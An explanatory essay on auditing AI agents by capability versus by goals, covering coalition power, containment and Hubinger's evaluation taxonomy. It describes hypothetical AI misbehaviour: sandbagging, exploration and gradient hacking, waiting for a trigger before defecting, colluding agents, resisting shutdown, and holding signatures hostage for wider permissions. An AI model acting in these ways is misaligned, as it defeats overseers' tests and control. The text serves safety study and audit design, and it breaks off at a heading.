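# Capability-based and goal-based audits of AI agents whose goals are hidden or changeable

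## What the two kinds of audit ask

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as using software tools or sending messages, to complete a task. Safety researchers disagree over what an auditor of such agents should examine. Some argue that an auditor can check only what the agents can bring about, alone or together, because nobody can see an agent's goals directly and those goals change with prompts, further training and the setting the agent works in. Others reply that capable agents could do many harmful things, and that an auditor who ignores goals cannot tell which of those things the agents will try to do.

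In a capability-based audit, also known as a preference-free audit, the auditor judges agents by what they have the power to do and uses no information about their goals. In a goal-based audit, the auditor judges them by evidence about what they aim at or how they tend to behave. The auditor may work for the developer or for an outside body, and the verdict usually informs a decision about whether to train, release or restrict a system. Most current agents consist of a large language model, which is a neural network trained on text, and software that connects it to tools, and auditors want to know about both.

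### Capability, access and structural power

Capability is what an agent would succeed in doing if it tried, but a test does not always make an agent try. When a model refuses to write malicious code, the tester learns how it behaves but not whether it could write the code. A model may also fail because the tester prompted it badly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step improved its performance significantly, so people had underestimated what it could already do. Getting a model to show its full capability in a test is called elicitation, and it can involve extra training as well as better prompts.

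An agent is "trying" to do a task if an instruction, a round of training or a goal of its own has directed its behaviour towards that task, even if the agent has no wishes of any kind.

A capability claim, such as "this agent can find this kind of software flaw", is also a claim about what the agent can do under particular conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes capability evaluations as tests of what AI systems can and cannot do. It lists the background that belongs with any result: the system's version, settings and tools, the interface the evaluator used, and the amount of computation available to the system.

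Access is the set of tools, data, permissions and channels that people have given an agent or that it can reach by itself. Some authors call these "affordances". Access is easily confused with capability. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, describes a model with an internet connection as "more capable" than the same model without one, and says it therefore needs a different and probably stricter evaluation. The advice is sound, but the connection changes what the model can reach, not what it knows how to do. Separating the two lets an auditor see whether a safety measure affects access or capability.

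Structural power is what an agent or group can bring about, given its capabilities, its access and the rules of the system it works in. Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of paying suppliers. The agent may be capable of forging a convincing invoice, but it needs access to the payment system to submit it. If the company's rules require a second officer to approve every transfer above a certain size, the agent also cannot make a large payment alone. If the company then installs another agent to give the second approvals, the two agents together can empty the account, even though the first agent's capabilities and access have not changed.

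An auditor of structural power therefore looks at coalitions, meaning any set of agents treated as acting together, from a single agent to all of them. Game theory formalizes a coalition's power with the effectivity function, which lists the sets of outcomes each coalition can force whatever everyone else does. Tests of one model at a time can miss such power. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a dangerous skill that the model lacks.

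Two of Anthropic's Claude products illustrate how the three terms differ. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that want Mythos for defensive security or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the models' safety documentation, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the more permissive safeguards on Mythos are the only difference between them.

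The safeguards work largely by sending flagged questions to weaker models. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that in most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go automatically to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Fable's own skills are unchanged. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos scored 75.3%. On two cybersecurity benchmarks, the page gives results for Mythos but not for Fable. An auditor who ran a cybersecurity test through Fable's public interface would be partly testing Opus 4.8.

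Both products therefore have the same capability, but they give users different access to the model's skills. Structural power differs as a result, so a group of people with a Fable account can do less damage to a computer network than the same people with Mythos. That difference lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. If someone got around them or stole the underlying model, structural power would jump with no change in capability. The safeguards can also catch harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement of an earlier pair built the same way, reports that this sometimes happened, though the safeguards triggered on average in fewer than 5% of sessions.

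### Goals and propensities

Fable and Mythos presumably share their inclinations too, since the same training produced both. Two terms describe what an agent is inclined to do. A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour serves to reach across different situations. The sign of a goal is that the agent changes its methods but keeps pursuing the same outcome. If the payments agent's goal is a larger budget, it may ask the manager for one and, if refused, write to the finance department or quietly move money between accounts. Any one of these acts alone would give an observer little reason to infer the goal. Seeing all of them, in circumstances that had little else in common, would be much better evidence.

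A propensity is how likely an agent is to act in a certain way in a given kind of situation. An auditor can estimate it by counting, without needing to know why the agent acts as it does. If the agent takes the action in *k* out of *n* test runs, *k*/*n* estimates its propensity in situations like those of the test, with a margin of error that shrinks as *n* grows.

A measured propensity need not reveal a goal. Suppose an agent interferes with an attempt to shut it down in 12 of 100 runs. Its goal may be to stay in operation, or it may be to finish its task, in which case the shutdown is just another obstacle. The agent may also be reproducing a pattern from stories about robots in its training text, or it may have misread the instruction. All four explanations fit the 12% figure, and only further tests can distinguish them. An agent that aims to finish its task should stop interfering once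 the task is complete, or once it learns that another system will finish it, whereas an agent that aims to stay in operation should continue. One goal can also produce very different propensities. For example, an agent that aims to stay in operation might never interfere where interference was bound to fail.

The literature does not always keep the two terms apart. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* treats unintended goals as one possible cause of a harmful propensity, which leaves room for others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, use the word "motive" for a group of five tendencies:

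- curiosity that takes a model beyond its assigned task
- self-preservation
- power-seeking
- a bias in favour of AI interests over human ones
- sycophancy, meaning the pursuit of human approval at the expense of truth or safety

They score all five from observable behaviour, so each score measures a propensity, whatever its label. A model could flatter its users in nine conversations out of ten because its training rewarded agreeable answers, without having approval as a goal that it also pursues in other ways.

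An auditor can use the 12% figure as it stands to make predictions about situations that closely resemble the test, without knowing the reason behind it. To extend the figure to situations nobody has tested, the auditor needs some justification, and good evidence of the agent's goal would be one.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Criminal investigators ask whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. Huang and colleagues trace their own framework to psychological and criminological theories that explain harmful conduct by motivation, capability and weak control together, and several assessments of AI risk now use means, motive and opportunity directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts the evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) into these three categories. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take,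 motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards.

A capability-based audit examines an agent's means and opportunity. Means correspond roughly to capability, and opportunity corresponds roughly to access and the rules of the surrounding system. Together they make up structural power. The auditor sets motive aside and treats any agent as if it might attempt anything within its reach. A goal-based audit centres on motive but also has to consider means and opportunity, because a tester must know what an agent could do, and in what circumstances, before setting up a situation in which the agent's choice is informative about its motive.

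Some arithmetic makes the relation plainer. Huang and colleagues give each model a score for misaligned motive (*M*), for harm-enabling capability (*C*) and for evasion of monitoring (*E*), and they multiply the three:

risk score = *M* × *C* × *E*

The factors are multiplied because all the conditions must hold at once, and a value near zero for any factor brings the product close to zero. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a capability-based audit in effect sets *M* to 1 for every agent and every harm. Its verdict is therefore the highest risk that the other two factors allow, not an estimate of the actual risk.

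The fit is imperfect, mainly because authors mean different things by opportunity. METR means the strength of the safeguards. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned behaviour in agents, opportunity is an opening in the situation that an agent could exploit. Its categories are based on the misaligned actions available to an agent given its capabilities and deployment. One category is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a loosely specified measure without doing what the measure was for. For Huang and colleagues, the third element is evasion of monitoring, which they assess partly through deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). Whether an agent deceives or sandbags depends on its inclination as well as its skill. An auditor who wants to leave motive out entirely would have to measure only how well an agent *could* evade its monitors.

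### The proposal of 2023

In May 2023, "Model evaluation for extreme risks", by Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, set out an influential version of the plan to run both kinds of test side by side. The paper deals with harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It argues that developers should run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out how capable a model is of causing such harm, and alignment evaluations to find out how prone it is to do so.

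Their table lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation (the ability to escape a local environment and run further copies elsewhere). For alignment evaluations, they suggested checking whether a model pursues long-term goals that neither its developer nor its user supplied, seeks power, resists being shut down, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against human interests. They also suggested checking whether it holds out against malicious users. They included goal-directedness in both kinds of evaluation, since pursuing a goal effectively is itself a capability.

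Shevlane and colleagues proposed a capability-based judgment of danger, in which a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model would behave as intended. They expected this assurance to be the hardest part. If a model said in a test that it did not object to being shut down, they wrote, that would be no evidence of how it would act given a real chance to preserve itself. They recommended testing across a wide range of settings and, eventually, studying how a model represents goals internally.

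They also limited the scheme to the properties of models and of the systems built directly on them. This left out accidents caused by incompetence and "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. A capability-based audit of structural power covers more than the dangerous-capability evaluations of 2023 because it includes the permissions, rules and other agents around a model.

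Dangerous-capability evaluations have since become central to the study of catastrophic risk from AI, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a work on automated auditing. Among the examples it lists are tests of Google's Gemini models in 2024, which covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Researchers have built alignment evaluations too, and few people object to running them. The dispute is over whether their results can bear the weight of a verdict, and it comes down to four points:

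- whether anyone can observe an agent's goals, from its behaviour or from the workings of the model, reliably enough to base a decision on them;
- how far goals and propensities shift when the prompt, the training or the setting changes;
- whether an auditor can verify structural power, and how long such a finding stays true;
- how well each kind of audit predicts the harm that agents go on to do.

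## Working out what groups of agents can force

A capability-based audit needs a way to describe power without mentioning what anyone wants. Game theorists developed one to study voting, by asking which groups of voters could force or block a result whatever everyone else did. The same method works for AI agents that share control of a bank account or a code repository.

### Games without preferences

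In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of actions, and each player's ranking of the outcomes. A game form is a game without the rankings. The rules of an election are a game form because they determine a winner for every possible set of ballots and don't depend on which candidates the voters prefer.

Suppose three AI agents, numbered 1, 2 and 3, handle a company's payments. Each agent either signs a payment or does not, without seeing what the other two do, and the payment goes out if at least two of them sign. Three agents with two actions each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Four of these contain two or three signatures and lead to the outcome *paid*, and the other four lead to *unpaid*. The agents, their actions and the outcome of each combination make up the complete game form. We assume the payment is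 fraudulent, so *paid* is the harm that worries the auditor.

Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, uses the standard definition of what a coalition can force, known as α-effectivity. For a coalition *C* and a set of outcomes *X*:

*X* ∈ *E*(*C*) if and only if ∃*a* ∀*b*: *o*(*a*, *b*) ∈ *X*

Here *a* is a joint action of the coalition, with one action for each member, *b* is a joint action of everyone outside it, and *o* is the rule that turns actions into outcomes. A coalition can force a set of outcomes if it has a joint action that puts the outcome in that set whatever the others do. *E* is the effectivity function, and *E*(*C*) is its value for the coalition *C*.

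The definition uses sets of outcomes because a coalition can often narrow the outcome without settling it. For instance, one agent may be able to ensure that money goes to one of two accounts, while another agent picks which one.

The order of ∃ and ∀ matters too. The coalition needs one joint action that works against every reply, not just a good answer to each reply. Wang (2026) illustrates this in *Beyond Ability* with the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each lay down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. Neither player alone can force the coins to match or to differ, but together they can do either. If one player could see the other's coin first, that player could force either result alone. An AI agent that gains permission to read another agent's decisions before making its own can gain power in the same way, without any new skill.

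### The three signatures

Agent 1 can either sign or not sign. If it signs, the outcome is *paid* when at least one other agent signs and *unpaid* otherwise. If it does not sign, the outcome is *paid* when both other agents sign and *unpaid* otherwise. Both outcomes are possible after either action, so agent 1 cannot force either outcome alone. The same is true of agents 2 and 3, because the rules are the same for all three agents.

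Agents 1 and 2 together can force either result. If both sign, the payment has its two signatures and agent 3 cannot stop it. If neither signs, agent 3 can add only one signature and the money stays where it is. The same is true of the other two pairs and of all three agents together. The eighth coalition is the empty one. It can force only what is bound to happen anyway, so here it can force neither result.

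Now suppose agent 1 obtains the key that produces agent 2's signature. Agent 1 can then use both signatures, only its own, only agent 2's, or neither, and agent 2 has no influence left. Agent 1 can force *paid* by using both signatures and *unpaid* by using neither. Agents 2 and 3 together cannot force either outcome, because agent 1 can supply two signatures or none, and agent 3's single signature makes no difference in either case.

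The table shows which of the two results each coalition can force.

| Coalition | Each agent controls its own signature | Agent 1 also controls agent 2's signature |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | neither | neither |
| 1 | neither | both |
| 2 | neither | neither |
| 3 | neither | neither |
| 1 and 2 | both | both |
| 1 and 3 | both | both |
| 2 and 3 | both | neither |
| 1, 2 and 3 | both | both |

Two rows change. Agent 1 goes from no control to complete control, and the pair of agents 2 and 3 goes from complete control to none. Agent 3 has the same skills, permissions and signature as before, so an auditor who examined it alone would find no difference, but an alliance with agent 2 now gives it no control.

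### Conditions that every effectivity function must meet

Not every pattern of *neither* and *both* could come from a real set of rules. An effectivity function is "playable" if it meets five conditions. Pauly lists four, because he builds outcome monotonicity into the definition of an effectivity function, and Wang sets out all five:

- Liveness: no coalition can force the empty set of outcomes, because something always happens.
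- Safety: every coalition can force the set of all outcomes, because whatever happens will be in it. (The name has nothing to do with safety in the everyday sense.)
- Outcome monotonicity: a coalition that can force a set can also force any larger set that contains it. Agents that can send the money to account A can make sure that it goes to A or B.
- Superadditivity: if one coalition can force *X*, another can force *Y*, and they have no members in common, then together they can force an outcome that lies in both *X* and *Y*. Each group simply carries out its own plan.
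- *N*-maximality, where *N* is the set of all agents: unless the outcome is bound to fall outside *X*, all the agents together can force *X*. No result is possible and yet out of reach of the whole group.

When the number of outcomes is finite, a function meets these conditions exactly when some game form produces it. Pauly stated this result without restricting it to finite cases. According to *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014), Goranko and colleagues later found a gap in his characterisation, which led to a stricter notion of "truly playable" functions that adds a condition. Ågotnes and Alechina note in *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (2018) that this condition follows from the other five when the set of outcomes is finite. An auditor who works from a finite list of harms can therefore ignore the extra condition.

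An auditor can use the conditions to catch mistakes. Suppose one tester reports that agent 1 alone can force *paid*, and another reports that agents 2 and 3 together can force *unpaid*. By superadditivity, all three together could force an outcome that was both paid and unpaid, which liveness rules out, so at least one tester must be wrong. The conditions also imply that a coalition never loses power by gaining members, so an auditor who knows that agents 1 and 2 control the payment does not need to test whether all three agents together do.

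### Full control, full inability and the cases between

A coalition that cannot force a harm may still be able to prevent it. Wang puts every coalition into exactly one of four categories, based on whether it can force a proposition, such as "the payment goes out", to be true and whether it can force it to be false. A coalition has full control if it can do both, positive determination if it can force only truth, adverse determination if it can force only falsehood, and full inability if it can do neither.

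In the original example, the single agents and the empty coalition have full inability, while the pairs and the group of three have full control. The one-sided categories appear when the company changes the number of signatures it requires. The table shows agent 1's position when it acts alone.

| Rule | Can force *paid* | Can force *unpaid* | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signature is enough | yes | no | positive determination |
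| Two signatures needed | no | no | full inability |
| Three signatures needed | no | yes | adverse determination |
| Two needed, and agent 1 holds agent 2's key | yes | yes | full control |

In general, if each of *n* agents controls one signature and a payment needs *q* signatures, a coalition needs *q* members to force the payment and *n* − *q* + 1 to block it. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising *q* makes the payment harder to force but easier to block. This is fine if blocking is harmless, but for an outcome such as an emergency shutdown, a coalition's power to block it may be more dangerous than its power to force it.

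Wang applies the categories to containment, the attempt to limit what an AI system can affect. A designer might require that the system be unable to force a security breach. Wang argues this is too weak, because the system might still be able to force the absence of a breach and use that ability as leverage. Under the three-signature rule, no single agent can send a fraudulent payment, but any one of them can hold up every payment the company makes, including wages, and could demand wider permissions in return for its signature. Full inability removes this leverage, because an agent that can force neither a breach nor its absence has nothing to bargain with on its own.

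Full inability is the stronger condition, but it would be unsuitable for some systems. A monitoring agent whose job is to block intrusions should be able to force the absence of a breach. Full inability also does not make the outcome safe. Under the two-signature rule, every agent is fully unable by itself, but any two of them can still send the money. Wang warns that an agent with no control alone can be pivotal in a larger group, and recommends requiring both that untrusted agents be fully unable and that trusted supervisors can enforce the safe result.

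She also proves a result that helps when a harm is hard to define. An auditor may not know whether the harm is "any money leaves the account" or "more than £1 million leaves". If an agent is fully unable with respect to both, it is fully unable with respect to every threshold in between, so the auditor needs to check only those two. For example, an agent that cannot force any loss at all cannot force a loss above £50,000, and if it also cannot keep losses to £1 million or less, it cannot keep them to £50,000 or less.

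### Why a change of goals leaves the function unchanged

We represent each agent's goals by a ranking of the outcomes. The auditor computes *E* from the list of agents, the actions open to each, and the rule *o*, without using the rankings. Two games with the same game form therefore have the same effectivity function, whatever the agents' rankings.

Suppose that on Monday all three agents aim to pay only genuine suppliers, and on Tuesday an attacker plants instructions in a document that make agents 1 and 2 try to empty the account. The pair could force the fraudulent payment on both days, so an auditor's report from Monday that any two agents could send the money would still be correct on Tuesday. Pauly describes the method as a study of what groups can achieve, "independent of what they prefer to achieve". He adds that predicting what the agents will do requires taking their preferences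 into account.

The proof assumes that the game form stays the same. Further training could give an agent both a new goal and a new skill, and the skill might add an action to its list. The effectivity function could then change because of the new action, not the new goal.

The auditor must also keep goals out of the list of actions. An agent may be able to forge an invoice and refuse whenever anyone asks it to. Forgery still belongs on the list, because a refusal does not remove the capability. If the auditor left out whatever the agent usually refuses to do, the function would depend on the agent's inclinations after all. (The list may also contain plain errors, which is a separate problem.)

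If agent 1 holds agent 2's key, agent 2 cannot prevent the use of its signature, so the auditor should attribute that power to agent 1. If agent 2 only tends to sign whatever agent 1 recommends, a strict capability-based audit leaves agent 2 in control of its signature, because a new prompt might remove that propensity. The audit still covers the danger because it already lists agents 1 and 2 as a coalition that can send the money.

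### What "can force" leaves out

A group can force an outcome if it can guarantee that outcome whatever the other agents do, including things they are unlikely to do. If agents 2 and 3 sign almost everything that reaches them, a fraudulent payment will usually go out once agent 1 submits it, even though agent 1 cannot force any outcome. The effectivity function does not include the probability of any action or outcome.

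Harms that happen because nobody objects are especially easy to miss. Suppose the company reverses its procedure, so that a payment goes out unless at least two of the three agents object. Staying silent now has the same effect as signing did under the old rule. Any two agents can force the payment by staying silent or stop it by objecting, and no agent can do either alone, so the effectivity function is unchanged. But if all three agents ignore the payment, the money now leaves the account instead of staying there. An auditor who looked only at the function would miss this, the most important difference between the two procedures.

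The auditor can partly fix this by asking the same question about the defenders. Suppose a human officer replaces agent 3. The officer alone cannot force *unpaid* under either procedure, so the officer needs the help of at least one AI agent to protect the account. An auditor who also records what happens when nobody acts will catch the change in the default.

The effectivity function also leaves out what an action allows others to decide. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) describes two AI-driven robots that control a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to the junior one. In one version, the junior robot then decides, while in the other, the gate closes whenever the senior robot delegates. Both versions have the same effectivity function, because the senior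 robot can force the gate open or closed in each and the junior robot can force neither. But the junior robot can influence what happens to the gate only in the first version.

The stolen key raises the same issue. By using just one of its two signatures, agent 1 can leave the decision to agent 3. If the software made agent 2's signature copy agent 1's automatically, agent 1 could no longer do this, but the right-hand column of the first table would not change. Chen and colleagues propose recording "actual powers", the exact set of outcomes that each action leaves open. An auditor does not need this detail to check whether a coalition can guarantee a harm, but may need it to predict behaviour. In Pauly's example, a player can guarantee outcome *a*, or can choose a different strategy that guarantees only that the outcome will be *a* or *c*. The second strategy adds nothing to the player's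 power as the function measures it, but a player who prefers *c* might well choose it.

### Chance, conflict and repeated rounds

The playability conditions rest on assumptions about how the system works. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, identify three and argue that they are too strong:

- every coalition always has some joint action available;
- if two separate groups each have an available joint action, they can carry out both together;
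- once every agent has acted, only one outcome is possible.

The last assumption matters most to an auditor, because real systems fail at random. Suppose the bank's software randomly rejects one payment in a thousand, regardless of the signatures. Then no coalition can strictly force *paid*, not even all three agents together. An auditor who applied the definition literally would conclude that no group could empty the account, even though any pair would succeed 99.9% of the time.

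A sensible auditor would count a coalition as able to force a harm if its probability of success is above a stated level. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, take a related approach to business processes that AI agents carry out. They give each step a chance of failure and compute the probability that a coalition completes the process. This probability assumes that the agents act, so an audit can use it without considering their goals.

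The assumption that separate groups can always combine their actions fails when agents compete for something. Chen and colleagues mention two agents in a room with one chair, where either can sit but not both. In the payments office, agents 1 and 2 might share a signing device that only one can use for each payment. Either could sign, but the pair could not supply two signatures, so a table built on the ordinary rules would overstate the pair's power. Chen and colleagues prove that effectivity functions still obey a definite set of conditions when this assumption fails, so an auditor can keep the method and adjust its consistency checks.

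Agents also act repeatedly, and a coalition may be able to do things over many rounds that it cannot do in one. Pauly's example is a six-member body that votes on a law. A subcommittee of members 2, 3 and 4 chooses one of two versions by majority, and then all six vote on it, with member 1, the chairman, deciding ties. If the law fails, it goes back to the subcommittee. Members 1, 4 and 5 can ensure that some version passes or block both for ever, but they cannot choose which one passes. Members 2, 3 and 4 can keep proposing the version they want, so no other version can pass, but they cannot prevent an endless stalemate. Members 1, 2 and 3 can force either version to pass or block both for ever. An audit of a single vote would not reveal which groups can cause permanent deadlock, which may itself be harmful in a system that has to deliver medicine or restore electricity.

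### What checking costs

Pauly also devised Coalition Logic, a formal language for statements about what coalitions can force. Its satisfiability problem is to decide whether any system could make a given set of such statements true. For example, a designer might ask whether some arrangement of permissions would let the finance staff make payments, let any two managers stop a payment, and leave every group of AI agents powerless. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the question. No known method is fast in every case. Adding Wang's full inability to the language does not make the problem harder.

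An auditor usually has the easier task of checking one system that already exists. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) analyses how hard this check is for ATL, a logic that extends Coalition Logic to events over time. If the auditor has a complete table of outcomes for every combination of actions, it is very easy to check whether a coalition can force a result in one step. But the table grows quickly as agents are added. With two actions each, three agents have 8 combinations and 20 agents have 1,048,576. Compact rules, such as "pay if at least two sign", avoid the huge table but make the check much harder in the worst case, because the auditor has to find a joint action for the coalition and show that no combination of replies defeats it.

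Treating interchangeable agents alike can reduce the number of cases to check. *No big deal* (Dyrkolbotn, Kaźmierczak and colleagues, 2012) groups such agents into roles, so that only the number of agents choosing each action matters. In its example of trains voting on which of them should ask to enter a tunnel, six trains have 46,656 combinations of votes but only 462 different tallies. For 20 identical signers, about a million combinations reduce to 21 possible counts of signatures. The method works only while the agents are interchangeable, which they no longer are once one of them holds another's key.

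Marino and colleagues measured how long it took to compute two standard indices of voting power for a simulated game of table football as the number of players increased from 6 to 20. The time grew exponentially because the indices depend on every possible coalition. The researchers concluded that such indices are unsuitable for the much larger processes of real organisations.

An auditor who looks only for small coalitions has far fewer to check. Among 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 coalitions of three, but about 10³⁰ coalitions of all sizes. Each check may still be difficult, but the auditor can start with single agents, then check pairs, and skip any coalition that contains one already known to be dangerous.

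### What the auditor reports

For each harm on the list, the auditor reports the smallest coalitions able to force it, meaning those that could no longer do so if any member left. Under the two-signature rule, the entry for a fraudulent payment is {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. After agent 1 obtains agent 2's key, the entry is {1}. The auditor doesn't need to list larger coalitions, because every coalition able to force the harm contains one of those listed.

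This list is more useful than a power score for each agent. Marino and colleagues compared two arrangements of a three-step workflow. In the first, only the last step depended on a single agent, while in the second, the choice of agents narrowed at every step. Both indices gave that single agent 1 and the other two agents 0 in both arrangements. An auditor could have used these scores to find the bottleneck, but not to work out which permissions to change.

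Wang proposes a similar summary, the size of the smallest coalition without full inability, meaning one that can either force an event or prevent it. She calls a system *k*-robust if no coalition of *k* or fewer agents can do either. Because the measure includes the power to prevent, it can rank systems differently from a list of harms. The smallest such coalition has two members under the two-signature rule but only one under the three-signature rule, where any agent can block a payment even though a fraudulent payment needs all three. An auditor concerned about both fraud and obstruction should therefore report two numbers for the three-signature rule, three agents to force a payment and one to block it.

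## The case for auditing capability

Any two of the three payment agents could empty the company's account, whether they aimed to pay honest suppliers or to steal. Advocates of capability-based audits start from findings like this one, which stay true when goals change. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An audit should rest on facts that the auditor can check and that will still hold while the agents are in use.
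2. An agent's goals meet neither condition. Nobody can observe them directly, and a new prompt, further training or a new setting can change them.
3. Structural power meets both conditions well enough. An auditor can test what the agents can do, look up their permissions, work out what each coalition could bring about, and repeat the work when something changes.
4. If no course of action open to the agents leads to a harm, they will not cause it, whatever goals they have now or acquire later.
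5. An audit should therefore rest on structural power.

The first premise is a judgment about what audits are for. An agent may be used for months on the basis of an audit, so the audit should not rest on a finding that nobody can confirm or that may stop being true when a user types a new prompt. The claims about goals and structural power are empirical, and both are matters of degree. Auditors have some evidence about goals, and a model can hide its skills by deliberately underperforming on tests (sandbagging).

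An opponent who wants to judge agents by their goals has to show both that auditors can identify those goals and that the goals won't change after the audit. Showing only one would be of little use, because auditors can't base a verdict on goals they can't identify or on goals that may change within a week.

### A limit that covers every goal

The claim that a strict enough limit on power covers every goal is a matter of logic. Let *H* be the set of harmful outcomes, *a* any joint action open to the agents, *b*\* the way the safeguards respond, and *o*, as before, the rule that turns actions into outcomes. The limit is strict enough if

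*o*(*a*, *b*\*) ∉ *H* for every *a*

Whatever goals the agents have, they can pursue them only by taking one of these actions, none of which leads to *H*. The auditor therefore doesn't need to list the possible goals, and the conclusion holds even for goals nobody has thought of.

This condition is stricter than showing that an agent cannot force the harm, because another agent may habitually help it. To meet this condition, the company could require a human officer's signature. The guarantee then depends on the officer refusing every fraudulent payment. A capability-based auditor still has to trust someone or something, but it can be a person or a simple piece of software instead of the agents.

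Few safeguards work every time, so a version with probabilities is more useful. If *g* stands for each goal the agents might have, then

P(harm) = Σ P(*g*) × P(harm | *g*) ≤ max P(harm | *g*)

The sum is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed its largest term. Suppose the best forgery the agents can produce gets past the officer once in 200 attempts. The chance that any given payment is a successful fraud is then at most 0.5%, however likely the agents are to attempt one. About five in 1,000 forgeries would still get through, so the company also has to limit the number of attempts. If the testers never found the best forgery, the true limit is higher than 0.5%.

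### Hubinger's four kinds of evaluation

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave probably the first clear explanation of why tests reveal capability more reliably than goals. He sorted evaluations into four kinds and identified what a tester must assume to trust each one.

| Kind of evaluation | What the tester does | What the tester must assume | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
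| Behaviour without extra training | tests the model as it is | the model does not game the test | capability and default behaviour |
| Behaviour after reinforcement learning | rewards success at the task, then measures success | no exploration hacking | mainly capability |
| Behaviour after training on matched examples | trains on some examples of the task and tests on others like them | no gradient hacking | capability |
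| Understanding-based | studies the model's internal workings | not yet known | possibly default behaviour |

Testing a model as it is could in principle show both what it can do and what its goals are, and most evaluations in 2023 were of this kind. But such a test doesn't penalise a model for misleading the tester. A model that recognises the test can behave well when the tester is checking for obedience and underperform when the tester is checking for a dangerous skill.

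Hubinger argued that more realistic tests would not reliably expose a model that hides its goals, because some evidence is easier to check than to fake. He used Paul Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. When Hubinger wrote, nobody was known to have found the primes, but anyone who had them could check them by multiplication. A model could behave well until it saw the correct primes, and testers who didn't know them couldn't fake that event. The example shows that a model willing to wait long enough could pass every test. It doesn't show that any model plans to do this, and a model this cautious would also pass up most real opportunities to do harm.

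Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, makes a skill harder to hide. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could rent cloud servers and use them to train other models. They let it practise in a sealed environment and reward each success, which makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. A habit of deliberate failure should therefore disappear. But if the model never succeeds, there is no success to reward. Deliberately avoiding success to keep training from reinforcing a skill is called exploration hacking.

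Testers can get around the problem by adding human demonstrations, which teach the model to produce some successes. But they often choose reinforcement learning because people cannot demonstrate the task. Hubinger suggested demonstrating a weak version of the task and letting reinforcement learning build on it. This should work as long as the model cannot tell which tasks people were able to demonstrate.

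Training on matched examples requires no exploration. Testers might write a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The model could spoil the result only by gradient hacking, which means steering how training changes it. For instance, it might commit to failing badly whenever it noticed that its goal had changed, so that training would not change the goal. Hubinger expected this to remain very difficult until models were well beyond human ability, except where a model could record its commitments in a database or edit its own parameters. Testers can rule out both exceptions by withholding that access during training.

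The two training methods measure slightly different capabilities. Training on examples from people tests whether a model can learn to do a task the way people do it. Reinforcement learning can find shortcuts, as when a program found a bug in the video game *Q\*bert* that gave it huge scores without skilled play. An auditor worried about theft by any route should want the audit to cover such shortcuts.

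Training a model on a task also destroys evidence about what the model would do by default. Suppose the payments agent refuses to forge an invoice in 100 out of 100 runs. Testers then train it on forgery, and it produces a convincing fake in 90 out of 100. This shows that the skill was present or within easy reach, but not whether the original agent would forge an invoice at work, because rewarding forgery changed the agent's tendency to forge. The testers can go back to a copy saved before this training, but it could have gamed the test in which it refused 100 times.

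Hubinger looked to understanding-based evaluations for evidence about what a model is inclined to do, ideally repeated throughout training so that researchers could catch deception before it took hold. He put question marks in place of the key assumption because nobody knew how to measure whether researchers understood a model well enough.

Hubinger still thought auditors needed to consider goals. Under his sample scheme, a developer estimates whether the next model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. If it could, the developer may train it only if tests of its goals also give confidence that it would not try. Hubinger thought capability tests were mostly sufficient in 2023 only because models were mostly too weak to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos behind an application process suggests that it is no longer safe to assume models are too weak to cause some harms.

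Advocates of capability-based audits can reply that tight access restrictions may keep even a very capable model from doing the harm, though such restrictions also make the model less useful.

### Least privilege

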